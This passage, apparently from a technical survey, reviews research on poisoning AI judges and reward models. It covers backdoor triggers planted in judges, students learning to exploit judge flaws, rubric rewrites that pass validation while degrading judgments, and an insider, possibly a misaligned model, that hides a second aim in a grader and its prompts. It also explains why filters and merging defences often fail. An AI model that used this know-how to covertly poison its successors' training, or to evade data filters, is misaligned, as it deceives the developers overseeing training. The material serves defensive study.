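Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on 100,000 examples from a public dataset in which every answer comes with written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. They added a trigger to 10% of the examples. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose scores the attack was meant to raise, to include the trigger in all its answers. The judge scored the Llama model's answers to 80 test questions, and attack success was the share that received a 5.

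The attackers differ in what they control. A web publisher can write text containing the trigger but cannot set its score, so Tong and colleagues added the trigger only to answers that already had a 5. An annotator can also change the score to 5, but cannot choose which examples the developer uses. A supplier of weights controls everything, so to simulate this attacker the researchers poisoned only examples with scores below 5, so that only the trigger could explain the new score.

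The table gives the mean score from a clean judge, then from the poisoned one, with attack success in brackets.

| Attacker | Rare word | Archaic style | Unusual syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | 1.31 → 2.33 (1.3%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
| Supplier of weights | 1.51 → 4.90 (93.8%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (62.5%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (87.5%) |

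The supplier could get almost perfect scores for answers that GPT-4o-mini rated about 1.6. The web publisher gained one point with one trigger and nothing with the others, and only one answer in 80 received a 5.

It is odd that the supplier did so much better than the annotator with the rare word. The dataset has equal numbers of each score, so about four-fifths of the annotator's random picks, or 8% of the data, also had their scores raised. The supplier needed far less. With the archaic style, the annotator did better than the supplier. The ranking of the three levels is therefore more trustworthy than the gaps between them.

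An attacker with a supplier's access could raise the judge's scores by poisoning 1% of the data (about 1,000 examples). The mean score rose from 1.4 to 4.6 according to the paper's main text, or from 2.03 to 4.54 according to its appendix. In both accounts, more than three-quarters of the triggered answers received a 5. At 10% poison, the attack also worked on judges built from Qwen1.5-7B (90% attack success) and Llama 3 8B (79%). It succeeded less often when the trigger was in the question (60%) or the rubric (67.5%) instead of the answer.

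Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for two smaller critics. A toxicity judge with 1 billion parameters labelled unsafe text as safe 83% of the time when the trigger was present, up from 45% before the poisoning. (The 83% is from the paper's table, but the abstract gives 89%.) The other critic, a document ranker built on BERT (about 110 million parameters), put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean ranker.

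### Why accuracy on clean inputs hardly reveals the backdoor

The toxicity judge's accuracy on clean text was 92.72% before the poisoning and 92.74% after. A test set without the trigger never activates the backdoor, and the other 90% of the training data still trains the judge to detect toxicity.

The test was also too imprecise to show much about the main judge. Tong and colleagues defined clean accuracy as exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini's score, and even the clean judge agreed on only 42.5% of the 80 answers. The standard error for 80 answers is about 5.5 points. Across the attacks, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8.

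Some of the poisoned judges did get noticeably worse. In the appendix's results for 1% poison, agreement fell from 45% to 22.5%. A version of the judge that compared pairs of answers fell from 78.75% to 53.8% when the supplier poisoned it. A developer who had trained a clean copy of the same judge would notice these drops. Someone who downloads a finished judge has no clean copy to compare it with, and could mistake 22.5% for a mediocre judge's normal score.

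### Filtering the inputs or repairing the judge

Input filters did poorly. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less predictable to a small language model, flagged 94% of answers containing the rare word but also 82.5% of clean answers. If 1% of answers contained the trigger, only about one in 88 flagged answers would contain it. Another filter, which looked for words that abruptly change the judge's internal activations, missed every rare-word and style trigger and flagged 20% of clean answers. Tong and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether the judge's written feedback contradicted its score, as it might if a backdoor had forced the score up. Llama flagged 77.5% of clean verdicts and 26% to 66% of poisoned ones.

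A word filter would flag many of the names and technical terms in ordinary answers, and it could miss a trigger such as an archaic style or an odd sentence structure, which contains no single suspicious word. A developer could instead paraphrase every answer before it goes to the judge, which might destroy the trigger. But paraphrasing also changes the answer's style, and people use language models as judges partly because they can assess style.

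Changing the judge worked better. Against the supplier's rare-word attack, showing the judge five worked examples lowered attack success only from 93.8% to 75%. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered it to 6.3%, but this requires data the developer can trust. The most successful repair was *model merging*, which averages the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base. Tong and colleagues merged the judge that scored single answers with the one that compared pairs. Attack success fell to zero, the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and clean accuracy rose from 45% to 53.8%.

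Suppose fine-tuning makes one judge by adding a change *a* to the base model's weights, and the other by adding a change *b*. Averaging the two judges' weights gives the base plus half of *a* and half of *b*. Each backdoor is then present at half strength, which was evidently too weak to produce a 5, but the general judging skills survive because both changes contain them. This worked even though both judges were poisoned. One had learned to write a 5 and the other to pick a particular answer from a pair, so their backdoors may have had too little in common to reinforce each other.

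The defence therefore depends on the other judge not having the same backdoor. If an attacker had poisoned both in the same way, *a* and *b* would both contain the backdoor, and averaging would leave it at full strength. Averaging also leaves a backdoor in the base model at full strength, so merging is a poor defence against a supplier who has poisoned the base model that both judges share. Merging also requires access to the weights, which a developer who rents a judge through a commercial service does not have.

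Even in these experiments, merging did not always work. When the merged model compared pairs, the supplier's attack still succeeded 58.8% of the time, down from 95% but well above the clean judge's 22.5%. Merging did not reduce the web publisher's one-point gain at all.

### Would a student ever find the trigger?

Suppose a developer rewards a student with scores from the supplier's poisoned judge. The formula given earlier for the best possible student predicts that the student would put the trigger in nearly every answer. The trigger, a rare word, added 3.4 points on a scale four points wide, or about 0.85 if the scores run from 0 to 1. With β at 0.04, this multiplies the trigger's odds by about e^21, or more than a billion. A trigger that began with a probability of one in a million would end up in over 99.9% of answers.

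But reinforcement learning strengthens only what the student already produces. The training run in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this value of β and has 256 attempts per step for 80 steps, or 20,480 in total. A trigger that the student produces once in a million attempts would appear 0.02 times per run on average, so about 49 out of 50 runs would never reward it. Even with 2,048 attempts per step, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it would appear only once in about 490 steps.

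A few lucky appearances are unlikely to be enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a student of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Nobody had poisoned these judges, but most of them sometimes accepted certain empty answers as correct. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of such rewards per step a loophole's *exposure*:

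exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the loophole × share of those that the judge accepts

The student exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. The loophole that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs. No loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. At 256 attempts per step, an exposure of 1.92 means the student earns the undeserved reward in 0.75% of its attempts, 7,500 times the rate of a one-in-a-million trigger. The student had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from each loophole before that loophole took off.

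Without planted examples, the student gave one of these empty answers about once in 9,000 attempts, and none of the three runs led to exploitation. To produce it, Lyu and colleagues had to plant such answers in the student's fine-tuning data. In all six runs where they did this, 60 to 76 planted examples out of 2,000 were enough.

The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and some triggers are much more common. A student may write in an archaic style more often than it opens an answer with a meaningless rare word. The rare word gave the supplier the highest scores in the static test, but it could be the least useful trigger in a training loop.

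An attacker could put the trigger in the question or the rubric, so that the student does not have to produce it. But if the trigger makes the judge give every answer a 5, no answer has an advantage in GRPO and the student learns nothing. To steer the student, the trigger must change how the judge ranks the answers, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

### Training students on a planted preference

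A planted preference can spread when it favours something that students already do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-4B. A 27-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge built on the same model added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Unlike a real backdoor, this bonus was not hidden in the judge's weights, but the student's training depends only on the total score.

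They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The student adopted the feature in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In those runs, it then scored 3 to 11 points lower on the task's benchmark than a student trained without the bonus. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the format in the health answers, which Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect were too rare there for the student to discover. A larger bonus made the student adopt a feature sooner but hardly changed how fast its use then spread.

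A rare trigger can also spread if someone plants it in the student. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed this with an uncorrupted reward in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the students would occasionally forward a question to a server controlled by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the students did this at most 0.2% of the time. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned a higher reward. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the students forwarded 40–98% of training prompts and 13–30% of unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers planted the behaviour more weakly, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify it.

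Qwen3-8B made 64 attempts per step, so at a rate of 0.2% the behaviour would appear about once every eight steps. This is far below the threshold of 1.92 per step in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, so that threshold is not a general safety limit. The difference may be partly due to Lai and colleagues' learning rate, which was 14 times as high.

A backdoored judge could play the same role as the server by giving the planted behaviour a higher reward. None of these papers tested a judge like Tong and colleagues' on a student that had also learned the judge's trigger. The closest evidence comes from Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, where the attack worked only when both the fine-tuning data and the reward model were poisoned.

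### Choosing among candidate models

The student does not need to discover anything if a developer uses the judge to choose among finished models, for instance to pick a teacher for distillation. Tong and colleagues measured something very close to this, with one candidate that the attacker had already trained to produce the trigger in every answer. When the attacker had a supplier's access and used the rare word as the trigger, the poisoned judge preferred the attacker's model to Gemma-9b-it 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. A developer who then trained students on that model's outputs could pass on other behaviours the attacker had built into it.

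This attack also depends on how much access the attacker has. Tong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could corrupt a judge trained on data from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site later renamed LMArena, by poisoning 2,400 questions and 900 votes, or 1% of each. But they base this on results for an attacker who chooses which examples to poison, and visitors to a voting site have at most an annotator's access. With that access, poisoning 10% of the data did not help the attacker in paired comparisons. The judge chose the attacker's model 25% of the time, compared with 27.5% before the poisoning.

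## A judge misled by small changes to its rubric

The attacks described so far alter a critic's training data or weights. An attacker can also target a judge's rubric, which developers routinely revise. *SPLICE* (2026) automatically rewrites a judge's rubric to bring its scores closer to human ratings, using 400 examples for validation, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares three language models at rewriting rubrics automatically. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rewritten rubric can pass validation and still make the judge much worse on other data. They call this *rubric-induced preference drift*.

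### Passing the benchmark and failing elsewhere

Developers usually check a new rubric on a *benchmark*, here a set of answer pairs with trusted preference labels. They then use the judge on a *target domain*, where they have no such labels. Ding and colleagues measure agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer as the reference labels. Drift has occurred if a new rubric meets two conditions:

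benchmark agreement (new) − benchmark agreement (original) ≥ −ε

target agreement (new) − target agreement (original) < −τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is a positive margin. The first condition means the new rubric passes validation, and the second means the judge gets worse where nobody is checking. Neither condition depends on intent, so an honest editor can cause drift too.

The judge in the main experiments was Qwen3-14B, and its weights never changed. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the rubric to correct examples labeled as the judge's mistakes. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but in the target-domain examples the judge had been right and Ding and colleagues had reversed the labels. DeepSeek-V3's instructions did not reveal this, so checking the rewriting model for bad intentions would not have stopped the attack. Ding and colleagues considered up to 30 candidate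 rubrics, kept those that did at least as well as the original on benchmark validation data, and chose the one with the lowest accuracy in the target domain.

They then tested the chosen rubric on 1,000 new pairs from each domain. The helpfulness pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and Chatbot Arena. The harmlessness pairs came from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (another safety dataset) and RMB (a test set for reward models).

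| Benchmark → target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → Arena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback → Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| UltraFeedback → Arena, problem solving | 72.8% → 73.0% | 61.5% → 57.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| HH-RLHF → PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |
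| PKU-SafeRLHF → HH-RLHF | 69.5% → 70.3% | 67.3% → 64.1% |
| RMB → PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.7% → 85.6% | 69.0% → 67.4% |

On RMB, the judge went from being right five times in six to doing little better than chance, while its benchmark accuracy rose by two points. A developer who saw only the benchmark would have thought the new rubric was an improvement. But this result is an outlier. The median fall across the seven pairs is 4.6 points, and the smallest, 1.6 points, is about the size of the sampling error. The 9.5-point fall on real-world questions is more serious than it looks, because the judge started only 11.9 points above chance.

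Like a backdoor, this drift passes validation because of a gap in the test data, but what's missing is the target domain rather than a trigger. The attack is therefore easier to use in training, since the student doesn't have to discover a trigger.

### What changed in the text

Ding and colleagues say the edits are natural and preserve the original criteria. They had an independent language model compare each altered rubric with the original 30 times, without being told which was which, and on the four main dataset pairs it chose the altered rubric every time. But the model also compared the original with rubrics from three simpler methods, and 14 of the 16 rubrics it reviewed won every comparison. Its choices are therefore little evidence of the altered rubrics' quality, but they suggest that asking a model to approve a new rubric is a weak safeguard.

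The published altered rubrics are complete rewrites that do not preserve every original criterion. The original helpfulness rubric lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities of a good answer, and tells the judge to ignore length. The altered versions replace those criteria with conciseness and favour the shorter answer when two are nearly tied. The one selected for creative writing also tells the judge not to assume that a task requires detailed creativity. The original harmlessness rubric gives credit for pointing the user towards safer alternatives. In the version selected for RMB, an answer that explains why a harmful request is wrong, or offers a legal alternative, counts as less safe than a bare refusal.

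Each of these rules sounds reasonable on its own, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would find nearly every line changed. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know where the judge would be used. For example, a preference for brevity suits simple factual questions but is a poor fit for creative writing.

One test question asks how a startup founder might introduce their business at a party. The judge agreed with the reference under the original rubric, preferring an answer that offered several phrasings. Under the altered rubric, it chose an answer with only one phrasing and said the other went beyond the task. Another question asks whether the assistant cheats at games. The reference answer says no and explains why cheating is unfair, but with the altered rubric the judge preferred a one-sentence denial because it engaged less with the question.

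### The same rubric with other judges

Ding and colleagues also tested the same altered rubrics on two other judges, Gemma-3-27B-it and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Target accuracy fell for both judges on all four main pairs, by 2.1 to 21.7 points for Gemma and 3.9 to 18.8 for DeepSeek-V3. An attacker can therefore develop a rubric on a cheap open model and use it against a judge they cannot run themselves.

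They repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B-it as the judge and tested the resulting rubrics on three models. Target accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of dataset pair and judge. They call the harmlessness results mixed because they measured the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. On RMB, the target accuracy of Gemma-3-27B-it started far above its benchmark accuracy, so a 21-point fall in target accuracy made the gap smaller.

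Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, give a reason to expect such transfer. They used three Claude models to grade reports on the security of simulated computer systems. Changing the rubric's content moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. The pass rate in their experiments therefore depended mostly on the rubric, although all three judges came from one developer.

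Weaker judges may follow their rubrics less closely. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for medical answers and checked whether a 7-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdicts. The judge did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another, though the reversed criteria were written by another 7-billion-parameter model, which may have made some mistakes. A small judge is still not safe, because the altered rubric could have done all its damage on RMB by changing 28% of the verdicts. A judge that ignores its rubric is also not much use to an honest developer.

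### Students trained on the altered labels

To test whether the drift would carry over to a student model, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They then used DPO to train students of about 2 and 8 billion parameters on the labels. They did this for the settings where target accuracy had fallen by 9.5 points (real-world questions) and 7.1 points (HH-RLHF → PKU-SafeRLHF), but not for RMB, the extreme case. For harmlessness, they chose uncensored students so that earlier safety training would not hide the effect.

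Each student wrote four answers to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain, and a reward model picked the best of the four. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the picks. The table shows how often it preferred the 8-billion-parameter student trained with the altered rubric to the one trained with the original, counting each tie as half a win.

| Training labels | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
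| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

If the rubric made no difference, these figures would be close to 50%. Two reward models, one for each task, also typically gave win rates around 40% on target prompts. The 8-billion-parameter student improved when trained on labels from the original rubric, but training on labels from the altered rubric generally left it no better than before, and sometimes worse.

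The students also did worse on benchmark prompts, even though the altered rubric had made the judge slightly more accurate on them. Ding and colleagues point out that validation uses a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes what the student writes. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one kind of answer. On HH-RLHF, the judge was right on 67.4% of pairs with one rubric and 69.1% with the other, but the two sets of verdicts could still differ on up to 63% of pairs. Scattered errors partly cancel out in training, but if the new errors mostly favour short answers and refusals, the student will learn to give those responses.

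The published examples fit this explanation. One student gave one-token answers to questions that called for a brief explanation after the helpfulness training, and another refused harmless questions after the harmlessness training. These are selected cases, so they show what kind of behaviour the students learned but not how common it was.

The size of the quality loss is less certain, because all the evaluators were models. DeepSeek-V3's instructions for comparing helpfulness closely match the original rubric, so a student trained on that rubric had an advantage. The reward models used neither rubric, so their similar results are better evidence of a real loss. Some of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste, since UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model and Chatbot Arena's from human voters. A user in a hurry might prefer the shorter answers.

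*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that replacing the rubric afterwards does not undo what the student has learned. The developer would have to relabel the data and train again. Ding and colleagues did not test how well that works.

### Why a majority vote did not help

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. They showed the judge a few correctly judged examples from outside the target domain. They took a majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B-it and DeepSeek-V3, all using the altered rubric. Finally, they chose again from the same candidate rubrics, requiring the chosen rubric to pass a second benchmark as well. The table gives target accuracy, with Qwen3-14B as the judge except in the vote.

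| Benchmark → target | Original rubric | Altered rubric | Four examples | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → Arena, real-world | 61.9% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| UltraFeedback → Arena, creative | 59.1% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 82.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| HH-RLHF → PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 65.0% |

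The vote recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, and on every pair at least one of the three judges did better alone. A vote corrects one judge's error only if the other two get the same pair right. Here all three followed the same altered criteria, which encouraged them to make the same mistakes. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on testing rubrics, also notes that agreement does not establish validity.

On RMB, the majority vote would have done poorly even if the three judges' errors had been independent. With the altered rubric, the judges were right 54.7%, 60.5% and 54.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 59.7% of the time, not far above the measured 56.9%, because the altered rubric had brought every judge close to chance. Giving each judge a separately written rubric might work better, but Ding and colleagues did not try it.

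The worked examples had little effect on Qwen3-14B and sometimes did harm. On the real-world questions, two examples lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-27B-it from 58.3% to 51.2%. The second benchmark helped more, removing between a third and just over half of the fall on three of the pairs. On RMB it removed none, because the same altered rubric passed again and raised accuracy on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%. This test may also overstate how well the defence works, because the search used only one benchmark to produce its candidates. An attacker who knew about both could look for rubrics that pass both.

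### Access to the target domain, and drift without an attacker

The attacker in these experiments has unusually good information. Ding and colleagues used 2,000 labelled pairs from the target domain, half to guide the rewriting and half to choose the final rubric. An insider or a contractor who maintains rubrics might have such data, but an outsider would probably have to guess what the developer's target data looks like. The experiments do not cover that case.

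If an attacker can get target labels, the developer can probably get some too. With 100 labelled pairs, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about 5 points. That is small enough to detect the collapse on RMB, but reliably detecting the median fall of 4.6 points would take about a thousand pairs or more.

Ding and colleagues also found drift when DeepSeek-V3 wrote new rubrics from general guidelines, with no reversed labels and no feedback on performance. Target accuracy for Qwen3-14B fell by 2.1 to 4.7 points. They take this as evidence that drift can arise without an adversarial aim. However, the selection was still adversarial because, as with the other rubrics, they chose those with the lowest target accuracy among the ones that passed the benchmark. The result does show that an attacker may only need to choose among rubrics that other people wrote in good faith. On the real-world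 questions, this produced half the effect of the full attack.

Asgari and colleagues provide better evidence of accidental drift. They asked Claude models to review rubrics for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, with no attempt to make the rubrics worse. Each rubric was a list of yes/no checks, and a security report had to pass them all. In two runs with Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one and 11.1% in the other. The model had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problems. They did not train a student, but such a rubric would reward one for meeting the reviewing model's standards instead of the developer's.

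They then tested rules for accepting or rejecting each revision. One rule rejected any revision that did noticeably worse on a set of labelled reports. It blocked the damage in nine of ten series of revisions. In the remaining series, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the labelled reports but lowered the pass rate for correct reports elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8%. Ding and colleagues produced the same failure on purpose.

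A stricter combination of rules worked better. It prevented automatic changes to checks that came from people or labelled data, and it used labelled reports to block new checks that failed correct work. Under these rules, nine of the ten series stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. Protecting the original criteria would have kept depth and creativity in the helpfulness rubric. The rule for new checks would have blocked the preference for brevity only if the developer's labelled examples included some where the longer answer was better.

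## A grader that rewards a second, concealed aim

Someone who fully controls a critic can have it reward both what the developer wants and something else, without needing a trigger or a subtly reworded rubric. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 12-billion-parameter student model this way. The official aim was to shorten its answers, while the concealed aim was to make it fond of either the United Kingdom or turkeys.

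### An insider who may not be human

The attacker in this scenario is inside the company developing the student. It could be an employee who can edit the training data or the grader's instructions, or a misaligned model that the developer uses to write training data or assign rewards. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) draws the same parallel: human insiders do harm by misusing access their employer gave them, and a model with unintended goals could do the same.

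Some models already have this kind of access. Anthropic's Claude models help to train their successors. Anthropic also uses them to assess the alignment of trained models, and acknowledges that in the worst case they might undermine this work. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways the model could cause serious harm.

Draganov and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the developer's defences, while the developer knows only the official aim of the training. But the attacker has to hide inside a legitimate training run, so the student must still learn to be concise and keep its general abilities, and neither its training data nor its behaviour can look suspicious. They argue that an attack that broke these conditions would be caught and so would not matter in practice.

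### Three rewards added together

The student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Draganov and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt. Each answer received three scores between −1 and 1:

- A fixed formula scored length. Any answer under a certain limit got full marks.
- A language model scored praise of the target. An answer that didn't mention the target got 0.
- A language model scored coherence, to stop the student from earning rewards with nonsense.

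Draganov and colleagues don't name the model behind the last two scores, so the critic's size is unknown. They also don't give the weights for combining the scores.

According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developers usually add the scores and standardize the total within each group. Once every answer in a group is short and coherent, the totals differ only because of the concealed reward. GRPO then gives that reward full effect, whatever its weight, as it would any bonus among otherwise equal answers.

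The missing weights may therefore matter less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the student often optimizes for the easy one regardless of the weights. Praising Britain is easy when the prompt is about Britain, and under the length formula a short answer with a compliment scored as well as one without.

### Why the attacker also changed the prompts

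A grader can reward praise only if the student writes some. The 500 training prompts came from Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions. About 2.2% of Alpaca's examples mention the UK, and 0.1% mention turkeys. With 32 prompts per training step and 16 answers to each, the student would have about 11 chances per step to praise the UK in a relevant answer, but only about one chance every two steps to praise turkeys. Lyu and colleagues found that students rarely learn to exploit a critic's flaw when they encounter it so seldom.

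So the attacker replaced some prompts with ones that invited the student to discuss the target. Replacing 25% of them (125 prompts) raises the number of chances to at least 128 per step. Some of the new prompts were hard to recognise as poison. Those for the UK covered subjects such as stately homes and shortbread, and some of the turkey prompts were about harvest feasts or family traditions and never named the bird. For the UK, Draganov and colleagues also tried selecting existing Alpaca prompts that touched on the subject, but there were too few of these to do the same for turkeys.

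A misaligned model that only grades answers could not have carried out this attack, because it could not have changed the prompts. Draganov and colleagues tested a training set without altered prompts, but they don't say whether the grader still rewarded praise in that run, so it is unclear how much the grader would have achieved alone.

Other concealed aims may not need altered prompts. Most of the bonuses that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted took hold on ordinary prompts. A student can praise itself in almost any answer, but few answers give it a natural opportunity to mention turkeys. Features also spread sooner when they were more common in good answers relative to poor ones. Three that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, or slightly more common, took hold by step 116, while two that were much rarer in good answers took more than 450 steps.

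### What the student learned

Draganov and colleagues measured the student's attitude toward the target with two sets of 50 questions. In the first set, the student had to name its favourite animal or country. In the second, it had to choose between the target and an alternative. The original model never named the target in the first set and chose it about 20% of the time in the second. They counted an attack as successful if, at any point in training, the student picked the target at least 20% of the time in the first set or 40% in the second.

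With 25% of the prompts altered, the students scored above 40% on the second set for both targets. Only the turkey student also began to name its target as its favourite. The student trained to like the UK leaned towards it when given a choice but did not name it as its favourite country. The scores were already close to their final level at the first checkpoint, a third of the way through training, so stopping early would not have helped much.

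The students also learned to write shorter answers, as the developer intended. But all the attacks lowered the students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. A developer who runs this test after training might investigate the drop and discover the attack, so the drop is a serious weakness by the standard that Draganov and colleagues set themselves.

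Training the model to be brief, rather than the concealed aim, may have lowered the score, because it could discourage the model from working through hard questions step by step. Draganov and colleagues do not separate the two possible causes in their discussion. If a run without the concealed aim lowers the score just as much, the developer may accept the lower score in exchange for shorter answers.

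They also compared the reward attack with one that used supervised fine-tuning. Gemma, instructed to love the target, wrote concise answers to 10,000 Alpaca prompts. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the target and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the rest. The fine-tuning attack needed 75% of the data to be poisoned, compared with 25% for the reward attack.

The two percentages are hard to compare. The reward attack altered 125 prompts, while 75% of the fine-tuning data is about 7,500 examples. But the reward attacker also controlled the score of every answer, and the student could see and repeat explicit praise, whereas the fine-tuning attack had to rely on text that never mentioned its target.

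### Filtering the prompts

Draganov and colleagues tested three filters that a developer could apply to the prompts before training:

- **Language model.** GPT-5-mini looked through the prompts for suspicious themes, then checked each prompt against the themes it had found.
- **Word frequency.** This filter removed prompts containing words that were unusually common compared with a clean dataset. They set it to remove 5% of clean prompts.
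- **Semantic.** This filter removed prompts whose meaning was closer to others in the suspect dataset than to those in a clean one. They set it to remove 1% of clean prompts.

As a control, they also removed 10% of the prompts at random. The table gives the share of altered prompts each method removed, with the share of clean prompts removed in brackets.

| Method | Turkeys, new prompts | UK, new prompts | UK, selected from Alpaca |
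|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| Language model | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Semantic | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

The semantic filter caught 68% of the altered prompts about turkeys but only 6% of the new ones about the UK. The turkey prompts were probably easier to find because they resembled one another but little in the clean data, which already contained plenty about the UK. An attacker promoting a common subject is therefore harder to catch with this method and needs fewer altered prompts to give the student a chance to mention it.

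The semantic filter would reduce the altered share of the training set from 25% to about 10% for turkeys, but only to 24% for the UK. On the fine-tuning data, the filters caught between 2% and 16% of the poisoned examples and did not noticeably weaken the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a later fine-tuning attack by the same group that survived 11 such defences.

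### Random removal worked about as well

After filtering, the researchers trained new students on the remaining prompts. The next table shows how often the students chose the UK over an alternative at the end of training. Without filtering, students trained on the new prompts chose the UK more than 40% of the time, and the selected prompts worked about equally well.

| Method | New prompts | Selected from Alpaca |
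|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 31% | 20% |
| Language model | 14% | 14% |
| Word frequency | 31% | 24% |
| Semantic | 37% | 27% |

The attack was weaker after every method, including random removal, which should have had almost no effect because it left the altered share of the prompts practically unchanged. Random removal did as well as the word-frequency filter on the new prompts, and better than the semantic filter on both sets. Draganov and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that the attacks on the filtered data "may have simply failed due to randomness in the RL training". The evidence that the filters work is better for turkeys, where they consistently beat random removal.

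The language model's results also suggest that chance played a large part. It produced the lowest scores in the table, yet it removed only 7% of the new UK prompts, the same share as random removal. With 50 questions, the standard error of each score is about 5 to 7 points. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, but the paper lists only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much.

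This uncertainty affects the attack as well as the defences. With the selected Alpaca prompts, removing a random tenth of the data brought the student back to the original model's 20%. The attack may be fragile, or the first run may have succeeded by chance. The UK result is therefore weaker evidence than the turkey result that a grader can reliably plant a concealed preference.

General ability varied too. Draganov and colleagues averaged MMLU-Pro scores over three checkpoints and report that the filters did not affect them. But at the final checkpoint, the students trained to like the UK scored between 19% and 57%, depending on the filter. A developer who saw such swings in ordinary training might not take a drop of 10 to 15 points as a sign of an attack.

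### False alarms on unusual data

The filters look for unusual prompts, which may not be poisoned. To test how much this matters, Draganov and colleagues calibrated two of the filters on general instructions, then applied them to a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

| Intended share of clean prompts removed | Semantic | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|
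| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

At the settings used against the attacks, the semantic filter removed 3.4% of the harmful requests in a legitimate safety dataset, and the word-frequency filter removed 11.2%. At the 10% setting, the word-frequency filter would have removed more than three-quarters of the dataset. The jump is so large probably because one suspicious word is enough to remove a prompt, so if a slightly stricter setting adds a word that appears in most harmful requests, the filter will remove most of the dataset.

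A developer could recalibrate the filters for each type of data, but this requires a clean sample of the same type. If an insider supplied that sample as well, the filters would learn to treat the poison as normal.

### A reward that nobody inspected

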